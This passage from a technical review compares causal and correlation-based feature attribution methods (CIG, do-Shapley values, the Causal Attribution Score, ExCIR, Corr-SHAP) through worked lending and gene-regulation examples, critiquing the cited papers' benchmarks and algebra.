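The result for roots is close to guaranteed by the design. When the model is linear, CIG gives a root its own weight in the model plus whatever it passes on, which is almost the definition of its CATE. If the causal links are also linear and the formula follows every chain of arrows, the two are equal. Other features fare differently, as the lending example shows when schooling causes income:

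| | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|
| CATE | 0.8 | 1 |
| CIG | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| causal Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |

CIG matches the CATE exactly for schooling, the root, but it is the only method in the table that ranks the two features wrongly. Raising income by one unit raises the score by one unit, but CIG credits income with only the 0.2 that schooling does not explain. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, make the same complaint about asymmetric Shapley values. In their example, the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, which wet the pavement and make it slippery. Asymmetric Shapley values give the season all the credit, although drying the pavement would change the prediction. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg therefore assign credit to arrows instead of features. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that CIG concentrates credit on roots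 and may undervalue intermediate features. Their benchmark has no separate score for non-root features, where the mismatch should be largest.

The main comparison also supplied CIG and causal Shapley values with the true causal mechanisms, which no analyst would have. This mattered little for CIG. Its correlations stayed close to the originals at every size when it was given only the arrows and used a surrogate fitted to the data. The use of a linear model is a more serious limitation. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so the choice of path cannot cause problems.

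CIG ran in minutes where causal Shapley values took hours. According to Michiels and colleagues' analysis, however, the computation for both methods grows with the square of the number of features if the graph is dense and the Shapley values are estimated by random sampling. CIG's computation grows more slowly only when the graph is sparse. To keep the Shapley calculation feasible at 464 features and above, they reduced it from 10 random orders to 4 and from 50 background records to 10. Some of the Shapley method's shortfall in accuracy at those sizes may therefore be sampling error. The expected-gradients version of CIG did worse than CIG with the same total number of steps, because it spread 100 steps over 10 baselines and so followed each path too coarsely.

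In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions against interventions on GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose internal state they broke down into thousands of features. They trained a small neural network to judge the sentiment of film reviews from 116 of these features and computed attributions for it. They then altered each feature inside the language model and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. SHAP and two gradient methods, including integrated gradients, agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were at most 0.28, and none significantly predicted the direction. Part of this gap may arise because the attributions explained the small network, while the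 interventions acted on the language model's own output. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence that they are right.

### Transcription factors in simulated cells

The second experiment with CIG used Dyngen, a simulator of gene activity in single cells. Each of five simulations had 10,000 cells and 2,548 genes, 48 of which coded for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on or off. A neural network learned to predict how far each cell had progressed through its development. Michiels and colleagues then checked whether the "backbone" transcription factors, which drive that development, ranked highest by attribution.

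CIG scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The best competing method was a SHAP variant that groups correlated genes. CIG took about 29 minutes for up to 3,000 test cells, including 21 minutes to fit the surrogate, while the expected-gradients version took nearly 19 hours. Causal and conditional Shapley values were too slow to run.

CIG had a large advantage in this comparison because it received the same regulatory network that defined the right answer. The comparison didn't include a ranking based on the network alone, such as one by the number of genes downstream of each gene, so it is hard to say how much the attributions added. Michiels and colleagues partly address this by noting that different transcription factors drive different stages of development, and a fixed network alone cannot identify a cell's stage. CIG ranked the relevant factors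 significantly above other genes in all six transitions between stages. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, did so in two, and integrated gradients in none.

### Blood cells exposed to interferon

For the third experiment, Michiels and colleagues used published measurements of blood cells from eight lupus patients. Some of the cells had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein that triggers antiviral defences. A neural network learned to recognize the exposed cells from the activity of 6,941 genes.

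Nobody knows the full causal graph for these genes, so the researchers started with known regulatory links from the OmniPath database. They dropped those with the weakest support and removed another 399 to break feedback loops, which CIG cannot handle. The final graph had 11,737 links among 3,792 genes. The remaining genes, almost half of the total, had no links, so CIG treats them exactly as integrated gradients does.

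A separate network, inferred from the training patients' cells, identified the transcription factors that respond to interferon. CIG ranked these factors higher than the other methods did, with enrichment scores two to three times as large. But it was much worse at finding differentially expressed genes, whose activity differs between exposed and unexposed cells. The table shows the percentage of top-ranked genes that were differentially expressed, as a range over seven cell types.

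| Genes counted | CIG | DeepSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 10 | 34–52 | 96–100 | 94–100 |
| top 100 | 57–75 | 78–96 | 75–93 |
| top 250 | 38–71 | 46–85 | 45–82 |

Michiels and colleagues explain that CIG is meant to find the regulators behind the response, whose own expression rarely changes much. This is plausible, since a transcription factor can become active without its gene being expressed more. But the enrichment test compared the responsive factors with all other genes, most of which are not transcription factors. A method that ranked every transcription factor highly, responsive or not, would also do well on this test. Ranking genes by the difference in attribution between exposed and unexposed cells reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a factor with many targets accumulates the differences from all of them. Comparing the responsive factors with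 unresponsive transcription factors would be more convincing.

The network also predicts a cause from its effects. Interferon exposure changed the genes' activity, so no gene caused the exposure. A high CIG score means that a gene influences other genes whose activity indicates exposure. The score may help a biologist choose which regulator to study next, but it does not measure the gene's effect on exposure.

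### Wrong arrows and missing causes

Michiels and colleagues tested how much a faulty graph matters by corrupting the links among the backbone genes in the simulated cells. The scores use the same scale as before, on which the intact graph scored 97.8.

| Change to backbone links | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| false links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

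Reversing a quarter of the links harmed the attributions more than removing half of them. A reversed link moves credit from the cause to the effect, while a missing link leaves credit where integrated gradients would put it. The data also may not reveal that a link is reversed, as with schooling and income. The pattern was the same in the benchmark with CATEs, and corrupting links among genes with no role in development made almost no difference.

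The effect of false links is small, probably because the surrogate has nothing to fit when two genes are unrelated, so the false arrow carries almost no credit. A false arrow between two features with a hidden common cause could still carry substantial credit, because the surrogate would fit the strong relationship between them.

In the closest test of a hidden cause, Michiels and colleagues deleted one of a feature's two parents from the graph, then compared the indirect effects from the fitted surrogate with those from the true mechanisms. The median error was about 29% of the size of the true effect with both parents present. Deleting one raised it to 74% when the parents interacted and 79% when their effects were additive. Much of this error comes from the deletion itself, because the method cannot assign credit along a missing arrow.

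A hidden common cause can instead give an arrow too much credit. In the earlier case where schooling and unrecorded family background each account for half of the 0.8 correlation, the surrogate still fits a slope of 0.8. With f = x₂, CIG gives schooling 0.8, twice the true effect of intervening on it. If family background explains the whole correlation, schooling still gets 0.8, although its true effect is zero. The surrogate fits equally well in both cases, and the attributions still add up to 1.

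## do-Shapley values and the Causal Attribution Score

SHAP attributes a model's output, f(x), to its inputs. The Causal Attribution Score and do-Shapley values instead attribute the real outcome, Y, or the effect of actions on Y. Both keep the Shapley formula and change the value function, and the Causal Attribution Score then rescales the results.

### From the prediction to the outcome

The change matters most when a good predictor is not a cause. Suppose loan repayment rises by one unit for each unit of income and depends on nothing else, income causes schooling, and the lender has no record of income. Its best model is f = 0.8x₁, which uses schooling (x₁) as a proxy for income. For an applicant with schooling of 1, the marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values for schooling are all 0.8. These values describe the model correctly, since schooling is its only input. But one more unit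 of schooling would raise the applicant's predicted repayment by 0.8 without changing her actual repayment.

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values for questions about the outcome. The value function is

v(S) = E[ Y | do(Xₛ = xₛ) ],

the average outcome after an intervention gives everyone the applicant's values for the features in S. If Y is itself a model's output, these are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. If the lender in the example recorded income as well, the do-Shapley values would be 0 for schooling and 1 for income. (cc-Shapley also targets Y, but it observes the feature being scored, so schooling would keep some credit as a proxy.)

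Jung and colleagues take their main example from the SHAP tutorial *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in which a company wants to know why customers renew. The three most important features in the predictive model are the discount offered, advertising spend and the number of bugs reported. The company cannot tell from this ranking whether more advertising would keep more customers. It also can't find out by entering a new advertising figure into the model, because it can run the model but not the process that makes customers renew.

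Shapley's theorem leaves open which value function v to use. Jung and colleagues prove, without fixing v beforehand, that do-Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four axioms. However, one of these axioms brings in the causal value function, because it requires the attributions of any group of features to approximate E[Y | do(Xₛ = xₛ)] as closely as possible. The theorem is therefore useful to someone who already wants to approximate the effects of interventions, but it gives an engineer auditing f no reason to switch to do-Shapley values.

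### One formula per coalition

Without experiments, the analyst has to work out v(S) from observed data and a causal graph. An interventional quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it uniquely. Suppose income affects both schooling and repayment, and schooling might also affect repayment directly. If the lender records income, it can estimate the average repayment among people with schooling of 1 at each income level, then average those estimates over the incomes of the whole population. If the lender doesn't record income, the effect of schooling is not identifiable, because the lender cannot separate it from the effect of income.

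The right formula depends on which features the analyst sets. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, use a small example about salaries. Age affects education, both affect seniority, and education and seniority affect the chance of a high salary. All the variables are binary. For an employee who scores 1 on all three features, their equations give these coalition values:

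| Features set to 1 | Formula | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| age | E[Y given age] | 0.693 |
| education | E[Y given education and age], averaged over everyone's age | 0.799 |
| seniority | E[Y given education and seniority], averaged over everyone's education | 0.588 |
| age and seniority | E[Y given education and seniority], averaged over education among people of that age | 0.775 |

The last two rows differ because setting someone's age also changes their likely education, while promoting them does not. The resulting do-Shapley values are 0.14 for age, 0.26 for education and 0.11 for seniority. In the same order, the marginal values are 0, 0.31 and 0.20, and the conditional values are 0.11, 0.21 and 0.19, so only the do-Shapley values rank age above seniority.

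Every coalition may need its own formula and its own fitted models. Jung and colleagues built estimators for two simple kinds of graph, one with no hidden common causes and one in which no feature affects another. Their best estimator uses double machine learning, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of how the features take their values. The estimate converges to the right answer if either model is correct. In simulations with three features, its ranking had a correlation of 0.8 to 1 with the true do-Shapley ranking, compared with −0.74 to 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values estimate a different quantity, so the gap mostly reflects how much the two quantities can differ.

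An analyst also needs to know in advance whether the calculation is possible. Jung and colleagues show that it is possible if no chain of hidden common causes connects a feature to anything it directly causes, though this condition is sufficient and not necessary. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives a sharper result, that the do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature by itself is identifiable. With thirty features, the analyst therefore has to check thirty effects instead of about a billion.

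### One causal model for every coalition

Parafita and colleagues avoid the separate formulas by fitting one structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes and random noise. The analyst supplies the graph and trains the equations until the model reproduces the distribution of the observed data. To find v(S) for any coalition S, the software fixes the features in S, generates the other variables in causal order, and averages the resulting outcomes.

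The approach is "estimand-agnostic" because the analyst never has to write down the estimand, the formula for a coalition's value v(S). It requires v(S) to be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observed distribution determine it. Any model with the right graph and distribution then gives the same v(S), even if its equations and hidden variables are invented. If v(S) is not identifiable, two models could fit the data equally well but give different values for the intervention, so the analyst still has to check identifiability first.

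Parafita and colleagues tested accuracy on simulated data with five features, repeating the experiment 30 times. They compared several kinds of causal model and found that those that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values. A linear model did worst, and flexible neural networks did best. The results were similar when they hid a common cause of two features. They report the errors only in plots. They supplied the true causal graph throughout and replaced the noisy outcome with the output of a trained model. This replacement means the experiment tests the causal modelling more than the explanation of a real outcome.

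Their second contribution saves time by recognizing coalitions that must have the same value. If schooling affects repayment only through income, then setting schooling has no effect once income is fixed, so v(schooling, income) equals v(income). On random graphs with up to 20 features, this shortcut made the calculation about ten times as fast as evaluating every sampled coalition, and twice as fast as only storing earlier results. The gain was smaller with 100 features, where explaining one record took 21 minutes 14 seconds with the shortcut, 25 minutes 20 seconds with stored results alone, and 26 minutes 1 second with neither. The shortcut saves no time if every feature affects the outcome directly.

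*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* extends this idea by listing every group of equivalent coalitions and evaluating each group once, which gives exact values. The number of groups can be as low as the number of features or as high as the number of coalitions. Across 156 real datasets, it was often well below the maximum. However, the causal graphs for these datasets came from a discovery algorithm and the experiments treated them as true, so the values are exact only for the assumed graphs.

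An error in the graph can matter much more than an error in the computation. Parafita and colleagues applied their method to a health survey, using a graph based on common sense and meant only as an illustration. The method ranked high blood pressure, high cholesterol and body mass index as the most important causes of diabetes. Smoking received an attribution of exactly zero because the graph had no path from smoking to diabetes, and more data would not have changed that. The single-model approach also lacks the protection of double machine learning, so an error in one fitted equation can carry over into the attributions.

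### Averages and individual cases

do-Shapley values add up to the difference between two averages, E[Y | do(X = x)] and E[Y]. They do not explain why this applicant's repayment differed from that of others with the same features. Parafita and colleagues show that if the noise in Y is additive and no hidden cause connects Y to the features, the remainder can go to the noise as an extra player. If the expected repayment is 1 and the applicant repays 1.5, noise gets 0.5. In their analysis of hourly bike rentals in Washington, noise was the second most important "feature", after the hour of the day.

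Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, object that averaging over the whole population can credit a feature that had no effect in a particular case. They trained a classifier on images of coloured digits in which hue was a clue to the digit, except that every zero was white. Changing the hue of a white digit does nothing, yet do-Shapley values still gave hue some credit for the classifier's output on zeros. Lee and colleagues propose counterfactual Shapley values, which average only over situations consistent with what was observed. These are harder to determine from data. In the digit experiment, the researchers could only put bounds on them, though the bounds for images of zeros always included a value of 0.

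### The Causal Attribution Score

Many features, such as age, are not things that anyone can change. The Causal Attribution Score, or CAS, therefore divides credit among actions. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, require the analyst to declare a list of actions, each with a baseline level and a target level. The value of a coalition S is

vₓ(S) = E[ Y(a(S)) | X = x ],

where a(S) means taking the actions in S and leaving the others at baseline. The person's characteristics, x, are observed and stay as they are. The Shapley formula then gives each action j a contribution φⱼ in the units of the outcome, and these contributions add up to the joint effect of all the actions.

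Suppose a lender can offer a borrower budgeting advice, payment reminders, or both, and expects these results:

| Actions | On-time payments per year |
|---|---|
| neither | 4 |
| advice only | 6 |
| reminders only | 4 |
| both | 8 |

Reminders help only a borrower who has had the advice. The contributions are

- advice: ½ (6 − 4) + ½ (8 − 4) = 3
- reminders: ½ (4 − 4) + ½ (8 − 6) = 1.

The local score is an action's share of the total, ignoring signs:

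Local CAS of j = |φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|.

This gives advice a share of 0.75 and reminders a share of 0.25. Measuring each action by itself gives effects of 2 and 0, and therefore shares of 1 and 0, because it leaves out what reminders add to advice. If the actions did not interact, each action's contribution would equal its CATE (its average effect for people with these characteristics), and the two approaches would agree.

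One global score averages the local scores, so every person counts equally. The other adds up the absolute contributions over all people before taking shares, so people with large effects count for more. Suppose advice adds nothing to a second borrower's payments and reminders add 0.5. The equal-weight scores are then 0.375 for advice and 0.625 for reminders. The effect-weighted scores are 0.67 for advice and 0.33 for reminders, because advice accounts for most of the two borrowers' extra payments.

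Shares also omit information that a decision-maker needs. If advice added one payment and reminders removed one, each would score 0.5 even though offering both would not change the number of payments. A signed version of the score shows this cancellation. Georgiades and Varnava recommend using the raw effects to choose an action. Even these require careful interpretation when actions interact. In the first borrower's case, reminders have a contribution of 1, but sending them alone would add 0 payments and sending them after advice would add 2.

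Georgiades and Varnava tested CAS in eight simulations, each with 2,200 people and three interacting actions. They estimated outcomes with a random forest and compared the local scores with the true ones. The mean absolute error was 0.107 for CAS, 0.173 for shares based on one-at-a-time effects, and 0.213 for shares based on each action's average effect in the whole population. In a separate experiment that varied the interactions, CAS's advantage over one-at-a-time effects was 0.091 when interactions were strong and −0.003, indistinguishable from zero, when effects were purely additive.

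This pattern is expected from the definition, because the true scores were themselves Shapley shares and the other two methods estimated a different quantity whenever actions interacted. The practical gain was also modest. CAS correctly identified the most important action for 80.3% of people, compared with 77.5% for one-at-a-time effects and 76.2% for population averages.

### Who responds to a bonus?

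Georgiades and Varnava also define Feature-CAS, which ranks characteristics by how much they explain differences in the effect of a single action. They apply it to records of 5,099 claimants from a Pennsylvania experiment on bonuses for unemployed people who returned to work. The outcome is the logarithm of time spent unemployed.

Double machine learning first estimated the effect of the bonus for each claimant. A random forest then learned to predict this effect from 15 characteristics, Tree SHAP divided each predicted effect among them, and Feature-CAS converted the results into shares. Feature-CAS is therefore ordinary SHAP applied to a model of the treatment effect. It does not use the coalition game over actions, and a high score does not mean that changing the characteristic would change the outcome.

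The comparison used SHAP on a random forest that predicted the time spent unemployed. The top three features were being under 35, being Black and being over 54 in SHAP, and being female, having exactly one dependent and filing for benefits in an area of low unemployment in Feature-CAS. Having one dependent rose from 13th place in SHAP to 2nd in Feature-CAS.

The shift is not evidence that SHAP is wrong. Suppose claimants under 35 find work four weeks sooner than others with or without the bonus, while the bonus shortens unemployment by one week for claimants with one dependent and has no effect on anyone else. Age is then the better predictor of time unemployed, so it ranks first for an official forecasting benefit payments. But only the number of dependents helps predict who will respond to the bonus, so it ranks first when the official is deciding whom to offer it.

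The second-place ranking of having one dependent is less certain. Its share was 0.121, between 0.123 for being female and 0.108 for the low-unemployment area, and their intervals overlap. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from refitting the models, which may be large. For one typical claimant, the estimated effect was −0.075 in the main analysis but averaged −0.155 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.120. Georgiades and Varnava do not report how the ranking changed between reruns.

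### When the assumptions fail

These methods can answer questions about the real outcome only under assumptions that SHAP does not need for describing a model. CAS requires that no hidden factor affects both who takes an action and how they fare. Suppose only motivated borrowers ask for advice, and they make two more on-time payments a year than other borrowers with or without it. If the lender has no measure of motivation, advice will appear to add two payments even if it does nothing. The scores will still add up to 1, so their total will not reveal the error. Random assignment protects against this in the Pennsylvania experiment, but Georgiades and Varnava's other dataset, on eligibility for retirement accounts, comes from a survey without random assignment. do-Shapley values can be estimated despite some hidden causes, but only if the graph still makes every effect identifiable.

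Another requirement is overlap, meaning that similar people must have had some chance of receiving every combination of actions. With ten actions, there are 1,024 combinations. If no low-income borrower ever received both advice and reminders, the model's estimate of that coalition's value for such borrowers is an extrapolation.

Collinearity causes the same problem for do-Shapley values. When income causes schooling, the effect of setting schooling to 1 is an average over everyone's income, including incomes that people with that much schooling rarely have. The data contain few examples of those combinations, even if the causal graph is correct.

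The actions must also be well defined. "Raise schooling by one unit" could mean a degree or an evening course, which have different effects on repayment, and an average over both may not match the effect of either. Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another's outcome, unless the analyst models that effect. If claimants who are offered a bonus take jobs that others would have filled, comparing them with claimants who weren't offered one overstates what the bonus would achieve if everyone received it.

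## ExCIR and Corr-SHAP: scores built on measured correlation

Causal attributions depend on a causal graph, which often cannot be determined from the data, whereas correlations can be measured directly. ExCIR scores each feature by how closely it moves with the model's output, without using the Shapley formula. Corr-SHAP keeps the formula and uses correlations to fill in the missing features and to choose which coalitions to sample.

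Earlier researchers tried to correct for collinearity in other ways. In 2020, Indranil Basu and Subhadip Maji proposed using a matrix of correction factors to adjust the features when calculating marginal Shapley values, so that the results would no longer depend on the correlations. Salih's Additive Effects of Collinearity, from 2024, splits a model with many features into one-feature models and uses them to estimate how the features affect one another and the outcome.

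### How ExCIR scores a feature

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced ExCIR (Explainability through Correlation Impact Ratio) in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*. It ranks features globally and does not explain individual predictions. It uses only the feature values and the model's output for each row of data.

1. Centre each feature, and the output, by subtracting the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles. Outliers affect this midpoint less than they affect the mean.
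2. In each row, multiply the centred feature by the centred output. The product is positive if both are above their midpoints or both are below, and negative if they are on opposite sides.
3. Add up the products to get N, and add up their absolute values to get D.
4. Calculate the score, CIR = ½ (1 + N/D).

If three rows have products of 4, 1 and −1, then N is 4, D is 6 and the score is 0.83. A feature scores 1 if every product is positive and 0 if every product is negative. The neutral score, 0.5, means the positive and negative products cancel.

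A score near 0 therefore means a strong negative relation, not an unimportant feature. If a lender's model gives lower scores to people with more debt, debt could get 0.03 while an irrelevant feature gets 0.5. Ranking features by strength requires using each score's distance from 0.5.

### Schooling and income again

In the lending example, f = x₂, so the model's output is income. Every product for income is a square, so income scores 1. For schooling, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income, the products average 0.8 and their absolute values average 0.854. Schooling therefore scores ½ (1 + 0.8/0.854), or about 0.97, almost as high as income, even though the model doesn't use schooling.

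For Gaussian variables, the score depends only on the feature's correlation with the output:

| Correlation with the output | CIR |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The score flattens out as the correlation rises, so it does little to separate a strong proxy from the feature it stands in for.

A feature that the model uses can also get a neutral score. Suppose the lender switches to f = x₂ − 0.8x₁. Schooling now has a weight of −0.8, but its correlation with the output is zero because the two terms' contributions to that correlation cancel. It gets the neutral score of 0.5, even though deleting it would change the model's output for almost every applicant. Carbohydrates would also score 0.5 in the breakfast example, where the best model uses them to correct the glucose reading.

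N is essentially the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which makes ExCIR a rescaled version of Haufe and colleagues' activation patterns. Both methods give credit to proxies but not to suppressors, and neither can detect a pure interaction like the one between the two coin flips. Sengupta and colleagues say that ExCIR explains associations, not causes, and recommend pairing it with a method that is more faithful to the model when faithfulness matters.

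### BlockCIR and a mistake in its algebra

When several features are near-copies of one another, they can all appear at the top of an ExCIR ranking. BlockCIR avoids this by scoring a group of related features as a unit. The analyst chooses the groups using subject knowledge or by clustering features by their correlations.

Sengupta and colleagues give two formulas for a group's score and present them as equal. In both, the denominator is the sum of the absolute products over all rows and all members of the group. The first formula is the share of that total from rows where the members' products add up to zero or more. The second is ½ (1 + N/D), with N and D now summed over the whole group.

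The formulas agree for a single feature, but they can differ for a group whose members disagree in sign. Take a single row in which one member has a product of +3 and another has −1. Their sum, 2, is positive, so the first formula counts the whole row as aligned and gives 4/4 = 1. The second gives ½ (1 + 2/4) = 0.75. The paper's derivation treats the absolute value of a sum as equal to the sum of the absolute values, which is true only if the signs agree. The paper does not mention this discrepancy, which was found by checking the algebra by hand.

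The difference can be large. Suppose the lender also records a feature equal to minus income and groups it with income. Their products cancel in every row, so the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0.5, although either feature alone determines the model's output.

The published algorithm uses the second formula, which is an average of the members' scores weighted by each member's D. In the lending example, the group of schooling and income scores 0.985, between the individual scores of 0.97 and 1. A group can therefore never score higher than its best member, so BlockCIR cannot detect information that the features carry only in combination. The weights also depend on the units. Recording income in cents instead of dollars gives it a hundred times the weight, unless the analyst standardizes the features first.

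### Speed and smaller samples

ExCIR is fast because it goes through the data once and never runs the model on altered records. In one comparison, it took 0.17 seconds, while LIME took 12.91 and SHAP took 24.89. An ordinary correlation coefficient would be fast for the same reason.

Sengupta and colleagues also claim that using 20–40% of the rows gives almost the same ranking three to nine times as fast. On three datasets, using 20% of the rows reduced the time from 18.3 to 4.1 seconds, from 25.7 to 5.3, and from 42.9 to 7.9. However, they say that retraining the model accounts for most of this time, although elsewhere they describe the model as fixed. Someone explaining an existing model has no reason to retrain it, and retraining on a fifth of the data would produce a different model.

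The evidence that the rankings stay the same is mixed. The main measure is the overlap between two lists of the top eight features, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This is a weak test when a dataset has few features. The iris dataset, one of the 29 benchmarks, has four features, so the overlap is always 1. The diabetes progression dataset, another benchmark, has ten, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.6.

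The paper lists the five datasets with the best overall agreement, which scored 1.000, 0.997, 0.997, 0.727 and 0.263. If the list was drawn from all the benchmarks, agreement on each of the others was at most 0.263.

A separate test used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of features in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The τ between the ranking from the full data and the ranking from 10% of the rows was 0.51. With 20% of the rows it was 0.47, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were in the opposite order.

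### ExCIR against other methods

Sengupta and colleagues compared ExCIR with six other global methods by measuring how well each method's eight highest-ranked features alone predicted the outcome. ExCIR came last on both classification and regression tasks. Its average classification accuracy was 0.622, compared with 0.729 for the next-lowest method and 0.769 for the best. In regression, its top eight features explained 64.5% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 78.4% for the next-lowest method and 87.3% for the best. One possible reason is that ranking by the raw score leaves out strong negative predictors, but the researchers do not say whether they ranked features this way.

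SHAP was not among those six methods. In separate diagnostic tests, ExCIR's ranking had a τ of 0.82 with SHAP's and 0.51 with LIME's. ExCIR and SHAP tied at 0.882 on a measure of how well the top features reproduced the predictions, and LIME scored 0.691. But on a synthetic benchmark with known importances, ExCIR's τ with the true ranking was only 0.29.

It is also unclear from these tests which formula the researchers used. When the outcome followed a sine wave, ExCIR gave the feature a score of 0.0046, which Sengupta and colleagues present as a failure to detect a nonlinear relation. But under the published formula, a feature with no detectable relation should score about 0.5, and a score of 0.0046 would mean an almost perfect negative relation.

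### The 2026 definition

Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, extended ExCIR to models with several outputs. They present the basic score as the one from the earlier paper, but the formula is different. If x̄ is the feature's mean, ȳ is the output's mean and m is the midpoint between them, the new definition is

CIR = n [ (x̄ − m)² + (ȳ − m)² ] / [ Σ (xⱼ − m)² + Σ (yⱼ − m)² ],

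where the sums run over the n rows. The supplement simplifies this to

CIR = ½ (x̄ − ȳ)² / [ var(x) + var(y) + ½ (x̄ − ȳ)² ].

Both versions of the formula measure how far apart the two averages are, relative to the spread of the data, not whether the feature and the output move together. Shuffling a feature's values across rows therefore leaves its score unchanged, even though this destroys any relation with the output.

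An example in the supplement shows this. The feature values are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the outputs are 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5, and the score is 0.426. Reversing the order of the feature values changes the correlation from 0.96 to −0.80 but leaves the score at 0.426. This objection comes from working through the definition, and the supplement does not raise it alongside the example.

In the lending example, schooling, income and the output all have a mean of 0, so both features score 0, even though income is identical to the output. If the lender adds 2 to everyone's schooling value, schooling's score rises to 0.5 and it ranks first.

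Sengupta and colleagues prove that the new score is bounded and rises with the strength of the relation, but the proof of the second property uses a squared correlation in place of the definition. Other parts of the supplement use ρ²/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. The formulas give different scores for f = x₂:

| Formula | Schooling | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 definition | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2026 definition | 0 | 0 |
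| squared correlation | 0.64 | 1 |
| ρ²/(1 + ρ²) | 0.39 | 0.5 |

The 2026 version of BlockCIR first finds the weighted combination of a group's members that has the highest correlation with the output, which largely stops members from cancelling out. It then scores that combination with the new definition, so the shuffling problem remains.

This makes the experiments hard to interpret, because it isn't clear which formula produced the scores. For example, on simulated data from 20 vehicle sensors, the braking feature scores 0.127 in one table and averages 0.392 in another.

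The most favourable result comes from brain recordings of people with dementia, mild cognitive impairment or neither. A model retrained on ExCIR's top eight features classified 65.1% of cases correctly, compared with 56.2% for SHAP's top eight. Age ranked first in ExCIR, which Sengupta and colleagues count as agreement with medical knowledge. But the 2026 definition would favour age for a much less interesting reason. If patients' ages have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the output is close to zero, age scores about 0.96 whether or not it predicts dementia. (SHAP also ranked age first, so the ranking itself may well be right.)

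Stability tests have the same weakness. When the researchers added random noise to the images given to a classifier, its accuracy fell from 95.13% to 89.85%, while the ExCIR ranking did not change. Random noise mostly averages out, so a score based only on averages and spreads would change little even if it had nothing to do with how the model makes its predictions.

The vehicle results also contain inconsistencies. Over 100 resamples of the data, the top eight features stayed the same and kept almost the same order, but τ for the full ranking was only 0.22. These findings are incompatible because, with 20 features, such a stable top eight would keep τ at about 0.3 or higher. In one comparison with SHAP, the text reports a significant advantage for ExCIR on two measures of faithfulness, but under the sign convention stated with the table, both differences favour SHAP.

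ExCIR is clearly faster than SHAP and LIME. On 5,000 rows of vehicle data, it took about 2 milliseconds, compared with 37 seconds for SHAP and 5 seconds for LIME.

### How Corr-SHAP works

El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues (2026), in *Corr-SHAP*, use measured correlations within the Shapley framework. Their method estimates each feature's Shapley value as follows.

1. Fit a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the features. The method uses the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which makes the estimated correlations less erratic when data are scarce or features are nearly collinear.
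2. Draw coalitions of the other features at random, choosing less often those whose members are highly correlated with one another.
3. For each coalition, replace the missing features with their averages given the known ones. Run the model with and without the feature of interest to get its marginal contribution.
4. Take a weighted average of the marginal contributions, to correct for the uneven sampling in step 2.

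The probability of drawing coalition S is proportional to

exp(−λρ̄) / [ |S| (d − |S|) × C ],

where d is the number of features, ρ̄ is the average absolute correlation among the members of S, and C is the number of coalitions of that size that exclude the feature of interest. The user sets λ, which controls how strongly the method avoids redundant coalitions.

As written, the formula divides by zero for the empty coalition, so any working program has to handle that case separately rather than skip it. In the lending example, the empty coalition has half the weight in schooling's Shapley value, and skipping it would reduce the value from 0.4 to 0.

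### The sampling penalty cannot move credit

Corr-SHAP penalizes redundant coalitions, but the correction in step 4 removes the penalty's effect on the attributions. This differs from the description in the abstract, according to which the method "systematically down-weights redundant features".

Let w(S) be the Shapley weight of a coalition, q(S) its probability of being drawn, and Δ(S) the feature's marginal contribution. Each draw gets a weight of w(S)/q(S), so the average over many draws approaches

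Σ q(S) × [ w(S)/q(S) ] × Δ(S) = Σ w(S) Δ(S).

q(S) cancels, which also removes λ and leaves the ordinary Shapley formula. El Hamdi and colleagues divide by the total of the weights, which introduces a small bias that vanishes as the number of draws grows.

Suppose a feature can join two coalitions with equal Shapley weights. Its marginal contribution is 0.2 to the first and 0.6 to the second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The second coalition is highly redundant, so the method draws it only 20 times in 100, and a plain average of the draws would be 0.28. The correction gives each draw of the first coalition a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each draw of the second a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each coalition then has a total weight of 50, and the weighted average equals the Shapley value of 0.4.

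The penalty can therefore affect only how quickly the estimate converges, and it may slow convergence. El Hamdi and colleagues measure efficiency by the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, 100 draws have an effective sample size of 64. Their error bound is tightest when all the weights are equal, which happens when coalitions are drawn in proportion to their Shapley weights, with no penalty.

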